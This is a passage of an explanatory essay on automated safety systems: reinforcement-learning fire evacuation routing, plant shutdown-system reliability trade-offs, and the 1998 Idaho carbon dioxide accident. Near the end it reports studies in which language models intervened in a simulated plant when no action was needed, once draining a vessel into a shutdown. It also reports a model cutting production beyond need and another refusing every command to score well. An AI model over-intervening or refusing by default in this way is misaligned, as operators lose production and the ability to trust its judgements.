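% occupied = 3.317 × 10⁻⁵ × C^1.036 × V × t

V is the volume of air breathed, in litres per minute, and t is the time in minutes. With 25 litres a minute for a walking adult and collapse at 30 per cent, the doses are 0.54 for the near exit and 0.25 for the far one. These are about a third and a quarter higher than before, but the dose for the far exit is still less than half that for the near one.

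### How the model learns

Safe Step uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its choices to raise the total. Its particular method is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each available action, including the rewards that will follow later. The standard training rule moves the network's estimate towards

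Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where s is the present situation, a is the action, r is the immediate reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The last term is the value of the best action a′ in the next situation, s′. In route planning, the situation typically includes the person's position and an action is a move to a neighbouring position.

Fang and colleagues derived the reward from the fractional effective dose. The simplest such reward would be the negative of the dose inhaled at each step, so that the lowest total dose gives the highest total reward. In the hallway example, the first minute adds a dose of 0.06 towards the near exit and 0.05 towards the far exit. The values of these first steps differ more than that because the rest of the walk adds 0.34 towards the near exit and 0.15 towards the far one. After enough simulated attempts, the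 network's estimate for the first step includes those later doses.

The attempts take place on a computer. According to NIST, the model learns from the building's layout and from a NIST fire simulator's output, which shows how the fire grows. Once trained, it doesn't have to simulate the fire as it happens. It would take live readings from the building's sensors and keep updating its recommendation.

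Other researchers had used some of these parts before. *Deep Q-Learning with Q-Matrix Transfer Learning for Novel Fire Evacuation Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated building, with spreading fire and bottlenecks, in which programs learn to get people out safely in as few time steps as possible. Pathfinder, a commercial evacuation simulator, already uses the output of a fire simulation to total the smoke dose each simulated person receives. Safe Step uses the dose to choose the route, whereas Pathfinder's dose values have no effect on where people go, according to Thunderhead Engineering's *Fractional Effective Dose Integration*.

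### The comparison with the shortest path

Fang and colleagues compared Safe Step with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for choosing a route through a network. Each stretch of the network has a weight, such as its length or danger, and the algorithm finds the route with the lowest total weight. It works outwards from the starting point, always extending the partial route with the lowest total so far, until it reaches the destination. This guarantees the best route if the weights are fixed, but in a fire the weight of a corridor changes while people are walking towards it.

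In one of two test cases, Safe Step's routes gave a fractional effective dose about 62 per cent lower than those from Dijkstra's algorithm. In the other, Safe Step found a usable way out and the Dijkstra-based model did not. The researchers then tested a more complex floor plan, also on one level, where Safe Step consistently produced lower-dose routes from arbitrary starting positions.

The benefit of a 62 per cent reduction in dose depends on the starting dose. Reducing the dose from 1.0 to 0.38 would cut the share of people incapacitated from 50 to about 17 per cent. Reducing it from 0.10 to 0.038 would cut the share from about 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, which is still welcome but would be hard to notice in any real building.

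It's also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributes to Safe Step's results. Unlike the older approach, Safe Step anticipates the fire and counts the accumulated dose, but Dijkstra's algorithm could do both if given a forecast. It would treat the same hallway at minute one and minute two as separate places, each with its own predicted dose. For a fire whose course is known, the algorithm would find the lowest-dose route exactly, so no trained model could do better. The advantage of a trained model is that it can recommend a route from live readings when nobody has a full forecast. A fair test of that advantage would give both methods the same uncertain information.

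Other work supports the need for prediction but doesn't settle how to do it. *Algorithmic Evaluation of Fire Evacuation Efficiency Under Dynamic Crowd and Smoke Conditions* simulated a six-level underground station and compared Dijkstra's algorithm with A*, a faster related algorithm. Once the simulation included crowding and smoke that reduced visibility, the longest evacuation times varied irregularly between the two, and the study recommends forecasting the smoke. Neither algorithm used a forecast, so the comparison can't show how much one would have helped.

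### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

If Safe Step's estimates were all three times too high, its sign would still point the same way. In the hallway example, the near exit would come out at 1.20 and the far exit at 0.60, so the far exit would still have half the dose. Adding the same amount to every route's total would not change the sign either. But when the decision is whether to evacuate, tripling the estimated probability of a leak can easily push it over the threshold.

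The 62 per cent figure is robust for the same reason. If the fire simulator doubled every gas concentration, the doses under both methods would double, and the percentage reduction for the same routes would not change.

Adding the same safety margin to every sensor reading can change which exit has the lower estimated dose. Suppose an engineer adds 4,000 ppm to each reading. The estimate then includes that extra gas for two minutes on the way to the near exit and four minutes on the way to the far one. The estimated doses become 0.63 for the near exit and 0.66 for the far one, so the sign now points to the near exit, and the dose people actually inhale doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. Any addition above 3,500 ppm has this effect. Multiplying every reading by the same factor would not change which exit ranks lower.

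Fail-safe handling of missing sensors could cause the same problem. If the far corridor had no working sensor and the controller tripled its estimate there from 0.20 to 0.60, people would take the near exit at 0.40. Uneven caution can also send people on an unnecessarily long walk. If the true doses were 0.05 for the near exit and 0.10 for the far one, tripling only the near estimate would raise it to 0.15, sending everyone to the far exit and doubling their exposure.

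If every estimate lies between the true dose and k times the true dose, the route with the lowest estimate has at most k times the true dose of the best route. Its true dose is no higher than its own estimate, which is no higher than the best route's estimate, which is at most k times the best route's true dose. Errors of up to 20 per cent therefore add at most 20 per cent to the dose, but errors of up to a factor of ten, like some in the chlorine models, could send people through ten times as much smoke as necessary.

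Even uniform exaggeration does harm once the controller compares routes with something else. If it triples all its estimates, the far exit's true dose of 0.20 becomes 0.60, which is above the common limit of 0.3, so a controller that closes any route over the limit would leave people with no way out. The controller might also compare the routes with waiting behind a closed door for firefighters. If waiting really means a dose of 0.30, and the controller estimates that correctly while tripling the doses on the routes, it would tell people to stay even though the far exit would give them a lower dose.

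In *A Deep Learning-based Approach for Unsafe Area Prediction in Building Fire Evacuation*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which areas will become unsafe so that exit signs can steer people around them. A map that labels areas only as safe or unsafe is easy to act on, but if the predictions are too cautious, every route may cross an unsafe area, and the map won't show which is least bad. This is a reason to keep the estimated dose instead of reducing it to a label.

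### From simulated fires to real ones

Safe Step's results come from simulated fires, not real evacuations, so they show only how well it picks routes under the simulator's assumptions. In a real building, someone may have wedged a fire door open, or the sensors nearest the fire may have failed. Either could make the dose estimates too high or too low in particular corridors and so change which route Safe Step chooses. The published comparisons measure how good the routes are, but not whether the predicted doses match what people would breathe, so they don't show whether the model is overcautious.

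The dose of toxic gas also doesn't measure every danger on a route. Heat can burn people even where there is little carbon monoxide, and thick smoke slows them down, so they stay inside longer and inhale a larger dose.

The current model covers a single storey and doesn't yet handle interactions between evacuees. In the hallway example, suppose 300 people follow the sign to the far exit, where the door lets through 60 a minute. The last person queues for about five minutes in 1,750 ppm and leaves with a dose of 0.45, more than someone who left at once by the near exit would have received. A planner would have to split the crowd, even though the far exit is the better choice for anyone evacuating alone. NIST plans a version with stairs and several storeys, and another that represents each occupant separately. In *When shortest is not safest*, Serrano, Lujak and Vizzari (2026) already study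 how to route many people at once through changing hazards, also in simulation.

Inspectors would also have trouble finding uneven caution inside a trained network. *A Hybrid Sensor-Fusion and Graph-Based Routing Model for Explainable Multi-Agent Fire Evacuation* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, argues that most AI evacuation planners become more adaptable but harder to interpret, and proposes a fully deterministic model instead. When each corridor has an explicit weight, an engineer can look up why the sign pointed left. The practical way to check a neural network is to run it on many fires, including some in which one sensor fails or one corridor fills unusually fast, and compare its choices with the best available route.

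*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Smart Firefighting*, the page for NIST's wider research project, includes plans to test the project's models in controlled settings. NIST's researchers estimate that technologies like Safe Step could begin to appear in five to ten years, and that wide adoption will depend on regulatory approval, reliability tests and integration with existing safety systems.

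## Plant shutdown systems: trading missed emergencies against needless shutdowns

Chemical plants and refineries have automated controllers that are much simpler than Safe Step but have far more authority. A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, a logic unit and devices such as valves, and it shuts down part of the process when readings cross a fixed limit. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a pipeline with three pressure transmitters. When at least two read 48 bar, the most that part of the pipework can withstand, the logic unit closes two valves, either of which can stop the flow alone.

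This system can miss a real emergency or shut the plant down needlessly (a spurious trip), even though it doesn't estimate how many people a burst pipe would injure. Because its parts are simple and fail at rates that engineers can estimate, a few short formulas can describe the trade-off between the two errors.

### Where the casualty estimate went

Engineers make the casualty estimate before the plant starts up, when they decide how reliable the shutdown system must be. They measure reliability by the probability of failure on demand, the share of real emergencies in which the system would not act. Standards divide this probability into four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 covers probabilities from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100, and each further level is ten times stricter. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) explain in *AI and Functional safety* that an analysis of the plant's hazards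 and risks determines the level for each safety function.

*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) describes layers of protection analysis, a common method. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the initial fault by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails, and compares the result with a tolerable frequency. The gap between the two sets the target for the shutdown system.

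Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor's cooling fails once every 10 years and the operators fail to correct it 1 time in 10. The reactor would then overheat dangerously once a century. If the company expects such an accident to kill two or three people, it might tolerate one every 50,000 years. The shutdown system can therefore fail in at most 1 of every 500 emergencies, which falls within SIL 2.

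An overcautious casualty estimate at this stage affects which shutdown equipment is installed. If the analysts assumed ten times as many deaths, and the company lowered the tolerable frequency to match, the target would become 1 in 5,000, which is SIL 3. Assuming that operators would not correct the fault would make the target another ten times stricter. In a survey of 225 companies reported by Vaudrey and de Salis (2017), in *Functional Safety*, 43 per cent assumed that an operator responding to an alarm reduces the risk tenfold, while about a quarter assumed a twofold reduction at most. These companies could order very different equipment for identical plants.

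Vaudrey and de Salis also cite a 2001 estimate that nearly half of refinery safety functions have a stricter specification than they need. The estimate is old and they do not give the underlying data, so it is weak evidence about plants today. Overestimating risk can endanger people, because the extra shutdowns it causes can make a plant less safe. Jahanian gives the usual account, in which overestimates waste money and the danger to people comes from underestimates.

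### Why faults become shutdowns

Designers normally make shutdown systems fail-safe. The valves in Ye's pipeline need something to hold them open, so they close if the power fails. Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen (2016) note in *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* that most of these systems shut the process down after certain component failures or a loss of power, which makes them prone to spurious trips. Some systems also trip when their self-checks find a fault that would stop them from responding to an emergency, much as the Albany complex cuts off the gas when a faulty sensor goes unrepaired.

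Spurious trips can happen without a broken part. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the examples of a flame detector that reacts to reflected sunlight and one that reacts to a welder's torch. The torch is a real flame, so the detector is working correctly, but there is no fire to put out.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety electronics, classes a failure that causes a spurious trip (a needless shutdown) as a "safe failure", but OREDA, a reliability database for the oil and gas industry, classes it as critical because it stops production.

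### Four arrangements of sensors

A designer can adjust the balance between missed emergencies and needless shutdowns by changing how many sensors must agree before the system acts. The four simplest arrangements are a single sensor, two sensors where either can shut down the plant, two sensors that must agree, and three sensors where any two must agree.

The formulas need four quantities:

- λD is the rate at which one sensor develops a hidden fault that would make it miss an emergency.
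- T is the time between the tests that find hidden faults.
- λS is the rate at which one sensor falsely signals danger.
- r is the time it takes to notice and repair a sensor that is signalling falsely.

A single sensor's average probability of failure on demand is about λD × T / 2, where λD is its rate of dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. The chance that the sensor has a hidden fault grows from zero just after a test to about λD × T just before the next one, so the average is half that.

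When either of two sensors can trip the plant, the system misses an emergency only if both have hidden faults. The probability of that at time t after a test is (λD × t)², which averages (λD × T)² / 3 over the test interval T. When both sensors must agree, a hidden fault in either one causes a miss, so the average probability is 2 × λD × T / 2, or λD × T. A two-of-three system misses an emergency if both sensors in any of its three possible pairs have faults, so the average probability is 3 × (λD × T)² / 3, or (λD × T)².

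Spurious trips work the other way round. If either of two sensors can trip the plant, false trips occur at a rate of 2 × λS. If both must signal, a false trip occurs only when the second sensor signals falsely before the first is repaired. The first false signal comes at a rate of 2 × λS and the chance of the second is λS × r, so the false trip rate is 2 × λS² × r. If any two of three sensors can trip the plant, the first false signal comes at a rate of 3 × λS and either of the other two sensors can produce the second, so the rate is 6 × λS² × r.

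The results below use invented rates. Each sensor develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and falsely signals danger once in 20 years. Technicians test the sensors every year and take a hundredth of a year, about three and a half days, to repair a sensor that has given a false signal.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Result | Spurious trip rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
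| One sensor | λD × T / 2 | 1 in 100 | λS | one in 20 years |
| Either of two | (λD × T)² / 3 | 1 in 7,500 | 2 × λS | one in 10 years |
| Both of two | λD × T | 1 in 50 | 2 × λS² × r | one in 20,000 years |
| Two of three | (λD × T)² | 1 in 2,500 | 6 × λS² × r | one in 6,700 years |

With two sensors, the designer has to choose which error to reduce. Letting either one trip the plant makes misses 75 times rarer than with a single sensor but doubles the spurious trips. Requiring both to agree almost eliminates spurious trips but doubles the misses. Moving an alarm's threshold involves the same trade-off. Adding a third sensor, by contrast, makes both errors much rarer, as better information does in signal detection theory.

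### Failures with a common cause

Those results look too good because they assume that sensors fail independently. Identical sensors often fail together, since the same technician may calibrate all three wrongly or the same dirt may block all three. Engineers usually represent this by β, the fraction of failures that affect every sensor at once. The probability of failure on demand then gains a term of β × λD × T / 2, and the spurious trip rate gains β × λS. In the original terms, each failure rate is multiplied by 1 − β. Ye adds the extra term only where the arrangement would otherwise tolerate one faulty sensor.

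If β is 10 per cent for both kinds of failure, the same sensors perform like this:

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | one in 20 years |
| Either of two | 1 in 900 | one in 10 years |
| Both of two | 1 in 50 | one in 200 years |
| Two of three | 1 in 760 | one in 200 years |

When common-cause failures are included, the two-of-three arrangement has about eight times fewer misses than a single sensor, rather than 25 times fewer, and ten times fewer spurious trips, rather than over 300 times fewer. Nearly all the remaining failures have a common cause, so adding more sensors of the same kind would hardly help, and no number of them could bring the probability of failure on demand below 1 in 1,000. That is low enough for the reactor's target of 1 in 500, but meeting the inflated target of 1 in 5,000 would require more frequent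 tests or sensors with less in common, such as a pressure gauge alongside a thermometer.

The value of β is usually the least certain input. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the IEC 61508 checklist for estimating it covers failures that cause misses, so it may not suit spurious trips, which can have other causes. For example, a stuck actuator can prevent a valve from closing but can't make it close too early. Published formulas also differ. One they list, from the Norwegian PDS method, gives twice the spurious trip rate for two of three sensors, or one trip in 100 years with these numbers.

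Valves can also cause spurious trips. If each of the two valves in a pipeline closes by itself once in 20 years, together they cause a spurious trip every 10 years, which is 20 times the rate from the two-of-three sensors. The valves are therefore the better place to start reducing needless shutdowns.

Voting also does little to prevent needless shutdowns from reflected sunlight, because three flame detectors of the same type, facing the same way, may all react to the same reflection. In the formulas this looks like a very high β, but it happens because the detectors can't distinguish the reflection from a fire, even when they work perfectly.

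### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511, the international standard for process plants, requires the company to specify a maximum allowable spurious trip rate for each safety function, according to Ye. The standard gives no formula for calculating the rate. Lundteigen and Rausand add that designers must consider the rate when choosing a design, but that the standard gives no method for doing so. Ye finds that safety engineers often ignore the requirement because they concentrate on the probability of failure on demand, which determines the safety integrity level (SIL).

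Some companies go further and assign each function a spurious trip level, based on what a needless shutdown would cost. On one such scale, level 1 applies to shutdowns that cost between €100,000 and €500,000, and level 6 to those that cost between €20 million and €50 million. Level 1 allows the function's internal faults to cause a spurious trip with a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The scale is useful because a company that uses it has to state how many needless shutdowns it will accept.

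Its weakness is measuring shutdowns in money. On the example scale, a small unit whose shutdowns cost €50,000 gets no level, even if restarting it is the most dangerous job on the site.

### The danger of restarting

Stopping a process is less dangerous than filling an occupied room with extinguishing gas, but it still carries risks. Lundteigen and Rausand mention that shutdown and start-up put extra stress on equipment, and that the risk of an accident is higher while the plant restarts. A trip can also create a hazard directly, for instance when the outlet valve closes on a vessel that is still filling.

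Vaudrey and de Salis say accident rates show that industrial accidents are more common during start-up and shutdown, but they give no rates. Without the number of serious accidents per restart for a particular kind of plant, nobody can calculate how many spurious trips are worth accepting to prevent one missed emergency.

The safer choice of design depends on how often restarts lead to accidents. In the reactor example, a real emergency reaches the shutdown system once a century. The either-of-two arrangement misses slightly fewer emergencies than two-of-three, which avoids about one accident every 460,000 years. It also causes about 19 times as many spurious trips, or nearly one more every 10 years. If more than 1 restart in 44,000 leads to an accident as bad as a missed emergency, either-of-two causes more accidents overall.

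That threshold is very low. A plant operator could go an entire career without seeing such an accident and still have no evidence that restarts are safer than this. The figure depends on invented failure rates, but shutdowns are much more common than missed emergencies in any reasonably reliable system, so even a small danger in each restart can outweigh a large reduction in misses.

### Bypassed protection

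Operators tired of needless shutdowns can switch the protection off. Vaudrey and de Salis describe explosion suppressors that plants disabled because of spurious activations. Ebrahim and Fisher, in *Visual Aid to Reduce Spurious Trips and Nuisance Alarms*, say that risk studies encourage engineers to add trips with little thought for running the plant, so operators have to bypass many of them to keep it running. Some bypasses stay on too long or permanently, and Ebrahim and Fisher conclude that such a plant is no safer than one without those trips.

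The arithmetic supports their concern. An either-of-two system with common-cause failures misses 1 emergency in 900. If operators bypass it for 1 per cent of the time, less than four days a year, it misses about 1 in 90, slightly worse than a single sensor that nobody bypasses. This assumes that emergencies are no more likely during a bypass than at other times. If operators use the bypass during start-up, the real miss rate is probably higher.

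Extra safety functions also take maintenance time away from the others. If technicians have too many systems to test and check the two-of-three sensors every three years instead of every year, the probability of failure on demand rises from 1 in 760 to about 1 in 170. The reactor would then miss its target of 1 in 500, although its design documents would still show it meeting the target.

Vaudrey and de Salis argue that total risk falls as a plant adds its first safety functions and rises again when it has too many. Their risk curve is a sketch rather than a plot of accident data, so a company can't use it to find the point of lowest risk. But it explains how caution at the design stage can make a plant more dangerous. An inflated casualty estimate leads to a stricter target and therefore more equipment, which means more trips, more restarts and more reasons to bypass the protection.

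### The case for keeping trips simple

A fixed trip responds the same way to a real emergency and to a sensor fault that looks like one. A trained model that used temperatures, flows and recent maintenance as well as pressure might distinguish the two. But most safety engineers are reluctant, with good reason, to let such a model control a shutdown.

The main problem with using machine learning in a shutdown system is that engineers can't show how reliable it is. Engineers measure how often hardware components fail. For software, they follow strict development methods and check that the program meets its specification. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the software approach doesn't work for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A developer could follow every recommended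 practice and still produce a model that fails to respond to a particular kind of emergency.

Emergencies are too rare for testing on real ones to fill the gap. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model misses no more than 1 emergency in 500, a company would have to test it on about 1,500 independent emergencies without a single miss. The reactor in the example has one a century. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026) describes the shortage of real failure data as one of the major challenges in chemical process safety, and uses simulated data instead. A simulator can produce any number of emergencies, but the test result then depends on whether the simulator includes the things that go wrong in real plants.

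Accuracy figures can be misleading here. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the 80 to 99 per cent accuracy typical of AI models falls short of what railway integrity levels demand. The comparison is loose, since accuracy is a share of judgements and the railway levels limit dangerous failures per hour. A model that caught 99 per cent of emergencies would miss 1 in 100, the same as the single sensor in the tables. The bigger difficulty is that emergencies are rare, so nearly all of a model's judgements are made when the plant is safe. A model that judges the plant once a minute makes 525,600 judgements a year, and wrongly ordering a shutdown on 0.1 per cent of them would mean over 500 false orders a year. Many of these would come in runs that each caused only one shutdown, but to match the single sensor's one spurious trip in 20 years, the model could be wrong only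 about once in every 10 million judgements made when the plant is safe.

Standards reflect these doubts. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, IEC 61508 does not recommend AI above SIL 1. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI to become part of a safety function only "in rare cases". The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) says developers will need other kinds of safety argument, because AI is built with methods so different from those that conventional standards recommend. More detailed guidance is being developed, but one part, an ISO/IEC technical specification with application examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

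Fixed rules have an advantage even in the very different task of checking operators' commands. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested four language models on 15 commands to industrial machines, each safe in one machine state and unsafe in another. For example, a machine may run at 100 revolutions per minute unless someone is blocking the light beam that guards it. Given the rules and the machine's state, the models judged between 0 and 13 of the 15 commands correctly in both states. A program that applied the rules got all 15 right, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had used the same rules to define the correct answers. The models were also small and fairly old, so stronger ones might do better.

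The experiment also shows that a model can score higher just by being cautious. Without information about the machine's state, one model refused every command in the full set of 50 cases and was right 66 per cent of the time, while another allowed every command and was right 34 per cent of the time. Neither could distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones. The model that always refused scored higher only because 33 of the 50 cases were unsafe. It would have scored lower in a real plant, where most commands are presumably safe.

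### What richer evidence could add

Defenders of learned models can reply that the reliability figures for fixed trips are also incomplete. The formulas cover broken sensors, but they don't account for the possibility that 48 bar is the wrong limit or that pressure is the wrong thing to measure. They also leave out the sunlight and the welder's torch, which a model with a camera image or a second kind of measurement could recognise.

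Whether that would help depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it could veto a trip, the plant would shut down only when both the sensors and the model indicated an emergency, as in the both-of-two arrangement. If the model wrongly vetoed the shutdown in 1 per cent of real emergencies, the two-of-three system's probability of failure on demand would rise from 1 in 760 to about 1 in 88. The veto could prevent at most one spurious trip in 200 years, because it can't stop a valve from closing by itself. This would be worthwhile only if a missed emergency were less than about 50 times as bad as a needless shutdown, and few people would accept so low a ratio for an accident that kills two or three workers.

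The calculation changes if the sensors work but are easily set off by harmless sources such as sunlight and welding. If these caused two needless shutdowns a year and the model prevented them all, the veto would do more good than harm as long as a missed emergency was less than 20,000 times as bad as a needless shutdown. The case for a learned veto is therefore strongest at plants with frequent false trips, where a better detector or a sunshade would also help most.

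Giving the model no power over the trip avoids this problem. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes such a system for ships taking on hydrogen fuel. One model estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings, and another forecasts how the gas will spread, with a margin of uncertainty. Operators can then respond before the gas reaches a flammable concentration, at which point a conventional system shuts everything down. The conventional system is independent of the models, so a bad forecast might prompt an unnecessary response but couldn't prevent the shutdown.

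The forecasts were off by an average of about 1.8 times the precision of the sensors. But Flehmig and colleagues tested the forecasts on gas released in an open-ended channel, because they knew of no public data from a ship's fuel compartment. They have not yet shown that operators who see the forecasts have fewer shutdowns.

Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, measured shutdowns, though only in a simulated chemical plant. Language models were placed above the plant's basic controls, where they could adjust settings within limits, switch on ready-made protective functions or order a shutdown. The plant's own safety system stayed in place below them. Across 39 episodes, the plant tripped 15 times with the basic controls alone and never with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 at its higher reasoning setting.

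The trips the model avoided would have been justified, because the plant was heading for a dangerous state until the model steered it away. A fixed table of rules, given the same information and options, avoided trips just as well. The model was much better at identifying the cause, which it got right in all 15 of the dangerous episodes, compared with 2 for the rule table. That could matter in an emergency that no ready-made function covers, but the benchmark doesn't include any.

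The models also tended to intervene too much. In 42 of 60 episodes where no action was needed, one of the four model configurations acted. In 41 of these the intervention did no serious harm, but in the other, the model mistook a passing disturbance for a compound fault, and its corrections drained a vessel until the safety system shut the plant down. Even when it was right to act, Sonnet-5 ran one of the reactor's feeds about 19 per cent lower than the conventional advanced controls did, although those controls also avoided every trip. Alhazmi attributes this to a default that puts the safety margin ahead of production.

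A shutdown system could also use a trained model's output without depending on it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), on self-driving vehicles, proves that a verified safety layer can use output from a separate model and keep its formal guarantees if the vehicle already needs that output to be correct for other reasons. Lane detection meets this condition, because a car that can't find its lane is unsafe whatever its safety layer does. A model that a chemical plant installed only to recognise false trips would not meet it, because the plant was safe without the model and could become unsafe by relying on it.

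## Idaho, 1998: a fire suppression system that killed without a fire

Shutting down a chemical plant needlessly mostly costs money, with some danger during the restart, but releasing carbon dioxide needlessly can kill everyone in the room. The gas has to make up at least 34 per cent of the air to put out a fire. People who breathe more than 17 per cent lose consciousness, convulse and die within a minute, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's report *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*.

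On 28 July 1998, thirteen people were preparing to service the electrical switchgear in Building 648 of the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory, a government nuclear research site. At about 6:10 p.m. they opened the last of eight circuit breakers, and within seconds carbon dioxide flooded the room. There was no fire, and no alarm sounded. One electrician died and three other workers were admitted to hospital, one of them in a coma, according to the Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation Board Report of the July 28, 1998 Fatality* (1998).

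### Thirteen people and 55 cylinders

A shed beside the building held about 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 55 cylinders of 100 pounds each. Any one of 14 heat detectors could trigger its release. The fire panel would sound an alarm, wait 30 seconds and then open two of the cylinders, whose pressure would open the other 53. A mechanical device in the pipework held the gas back for another 25 seconds. People had about 55 seconds to get out, and nobody could stop the sequence once it had started.

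At a briefing that afternoon, an operator asked whether the crew should take the electric control heads off the cylinders, which would have physically disconnected the gas from the panel. The operator was told that disabling the release in the panel's software would prevent a discharge for any reason. Staff disabled the release that way at 5:44 p.m.

Survivors described a hiss, a "woosh" and then a white fog in which they could see nothing. Most ran towards the west door, which was open because the cables for the portable lights passed through it. Eight people got out, and five lay unconscious inside. One man couldn't find the south exit and put his arm through a wired-glass window before he passed out.

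The power cut also delayed the rescue. A van carrying breathing apparatus was stuck behind an electric garage door, and the door's manual chain didn't work. While others spent about five minutes starting a generator, workers and security officers went into the gas without breathing equipment. They brought out three people, and firefighters brought out the last two about 20 minutes after the release.

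The board estimated that the room held about 50 per cent carbon dioxide. According to the EPA's figures, all five people left inside should have died within about a minute, but four survived, including the one whom firefighters reached last. Nobody measured the gas where they lay, and the open door may have let in fresh air, so their survival doesn't show that the EPA's figures are wrong. But a controller that applied those figures to the whole room would have predicted that all five would die, when only one did.

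### How a power cut opened the valves

Two independent laboratories and the site's contractor, Lockheed Martin Idaho Technologies, later traced the release to a design defect in the fire panel, a Notifier AFP-200. The Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Supplemental Response to the Type A Accident Investigation Board Report* (1999) describes the defect.

The panel's microprocessor ran on 5 volts. When the mains failed, a relay took one to three seconds to connect the backup battery. This gap was normally harmless because current from the battery flowed backwards through the panel's built-in charger and kept the processor running. But the panel in Building 648 had a separate charger, which required the installer to cut a link on the circuit board, as the manual instructed. This also cut off the backward current, so the processor's voltage sagged. At around 3 volts, the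 processor began to produce random pulses.

A logic chip fired the release circuit when pulses arrived at its data and clock inputs at the same time. Normally only a genuine command caused this, but the random pulses sometimes did too. The release circuit had a separate supply of about 24 volts, whose voltage fell more slowly and could still open the valves after the processor had begun to fail. In one test on the Building 648 panel, the circuit fired 0.36 seconds after the mains went off.

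The alarm, the 30-second delay and the disabled release were all instructions in the panel's program. The pulses bypassed that program, which is also why the panel's log recorded nothing. One failing chip defeated what appeared to be several safeguards, an extreme case of the common-cause failures that limit the reliability of a plant's shutdown system.

The 25-second mechanical delay apparently worked. The board concluded that the crew had cut the panel's power with an earlier breaker, and that the delay had held the gas back until they opened the last one. For about 25 seconds, nobody knew the gas was coming. A pressure switch on the pipe could have sounded the alarm at the start of that interval. The preliminary plans of 1971 included such switches, but the designers removed them.

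The separate charger was the result of a precaution. The site's engineering standard required 60 hours of battery backup so that the building would keep its fire protection through a long power cut. That much backup required a large battery, and the manual required a separate charger for batteries that size. With the panel configured this way, a power cut could release the gas.

### Ten power cuts without a discharge

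In the 16 months before the accident, the panel had lost mains power ten times without releasing the gas. Three of the outages were for changing chips in the panel, three were for acceptance tests and four were for other work nearby.

After the accident, the laboratories and the contractor cut the power to vulnerable panels more than 1,000 times. At least one release head fired in more than 30 of these tests, or about 3 per cent. No release heads fired in over 600 power cuts with the built-in charger and a good battery.

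If a panel with this defect had a 3 per cent chance of discharging at each power cut, it had a 74 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰) of getting through ten cuts without a discharge. Someone who initially gave the defect a 50 per cent probability should therefore have lowered it only to 42 per cent after ten uneventful cuts.

The ten trials showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that the panel discharged in fewer than about 26 per cent of power cuts. If the true rate were 3 per cent, the site would have needed 99 power cuts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one discharge.

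Even this overstates the value of the ten trials as evidence, because it treats all power cuts as alike. Heat made the panel fire more often, and the accident happened on a hot July evening. When the board re-created the events in August, the first attempt fired both release heads, which would have been unlikely if the rate in those conditions was only 3 per cent. Earlier cuts in cooler weather, some of them before technicians changed the chips, were weak evidence of what the panel would do that evening.

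An example with invented numbers shows how reliable the panel would have had to be to justify skipping the physical lockout. Suppose that removing and refitting the control heads takes two people an hour, and that a discharge on the crew would take 40 years of life, or about 350,000 hours, from one person. The lockout is justified if the expected loss of life without it is more than the two hours of work, which means a chance of discharge above 1 in 175,000. To show that the chance was lower than that, the site would have needed over 500,000 power cuts without a discharge.

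### The board and the contractor

The Department of Energy's board finished its work before anyone had identified the defect. It suspected that a voltage surge had reached the release circuits, perhaps helped by wiring that didn't follow the manufacturer's instructions. It called the accident avoidable and blamed the missing lockout, the faulty design and installation of the alarm, and poor training more than the electronics. The department's analysis of causes traces these failures to managers who accepted informal work controls and had no systematic way of turning safety requirements into procedures.

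Plenty of evidence supported that view. A 1982 site procedure required staff to remove the control heads before maintenance that could cause a release. According to the board's chronology, crews had locked out the gas for electrical maintenance in the same building in February and May 1998. The chronology also lists an accidental release in 1978, caused by a steam leak.

The contractor's reply, published in April 1999, blamed the panel and maintained that the contractor's staff had followed the rules. Its evidence about the electronics was much stronger than the board's. The panels fired with or without the auxiliary power supply that the board had suspected, and more than 12,000 power cycles with deliberate electrical noise produced no false release. Two testing organisations had approved the panel, apparently without finding the defect. Notifier had removed the separate charger from its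 manual in August 1997, after the Idaho installation, but the contractor says Notifier never told it.

The contractor's argument about lockout is less convincing. The contractor pointed out that the federal lockout rule covers the equipment under repair, and the crew was working on switchgear, not the gas system. The fire code required a lockout only when people "not familiar with the systems and their operation" were present. The contractor argued that the crew was familiar with the system because they had discussed it at the briefing, reacted at once to the discharge and passed warning signs on the doors.

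The workers' escape from the white fog doesn't show that they understood the fire panel. At the briefing, the crew had accepted a wrong answer to the most important question about the system. The board reported that workers variously described the alarm as a buzzer, a bell and a siren, and that the required warning signs were missing. After the accident, Notifier told the board that disabling the release in software was not a lockout.

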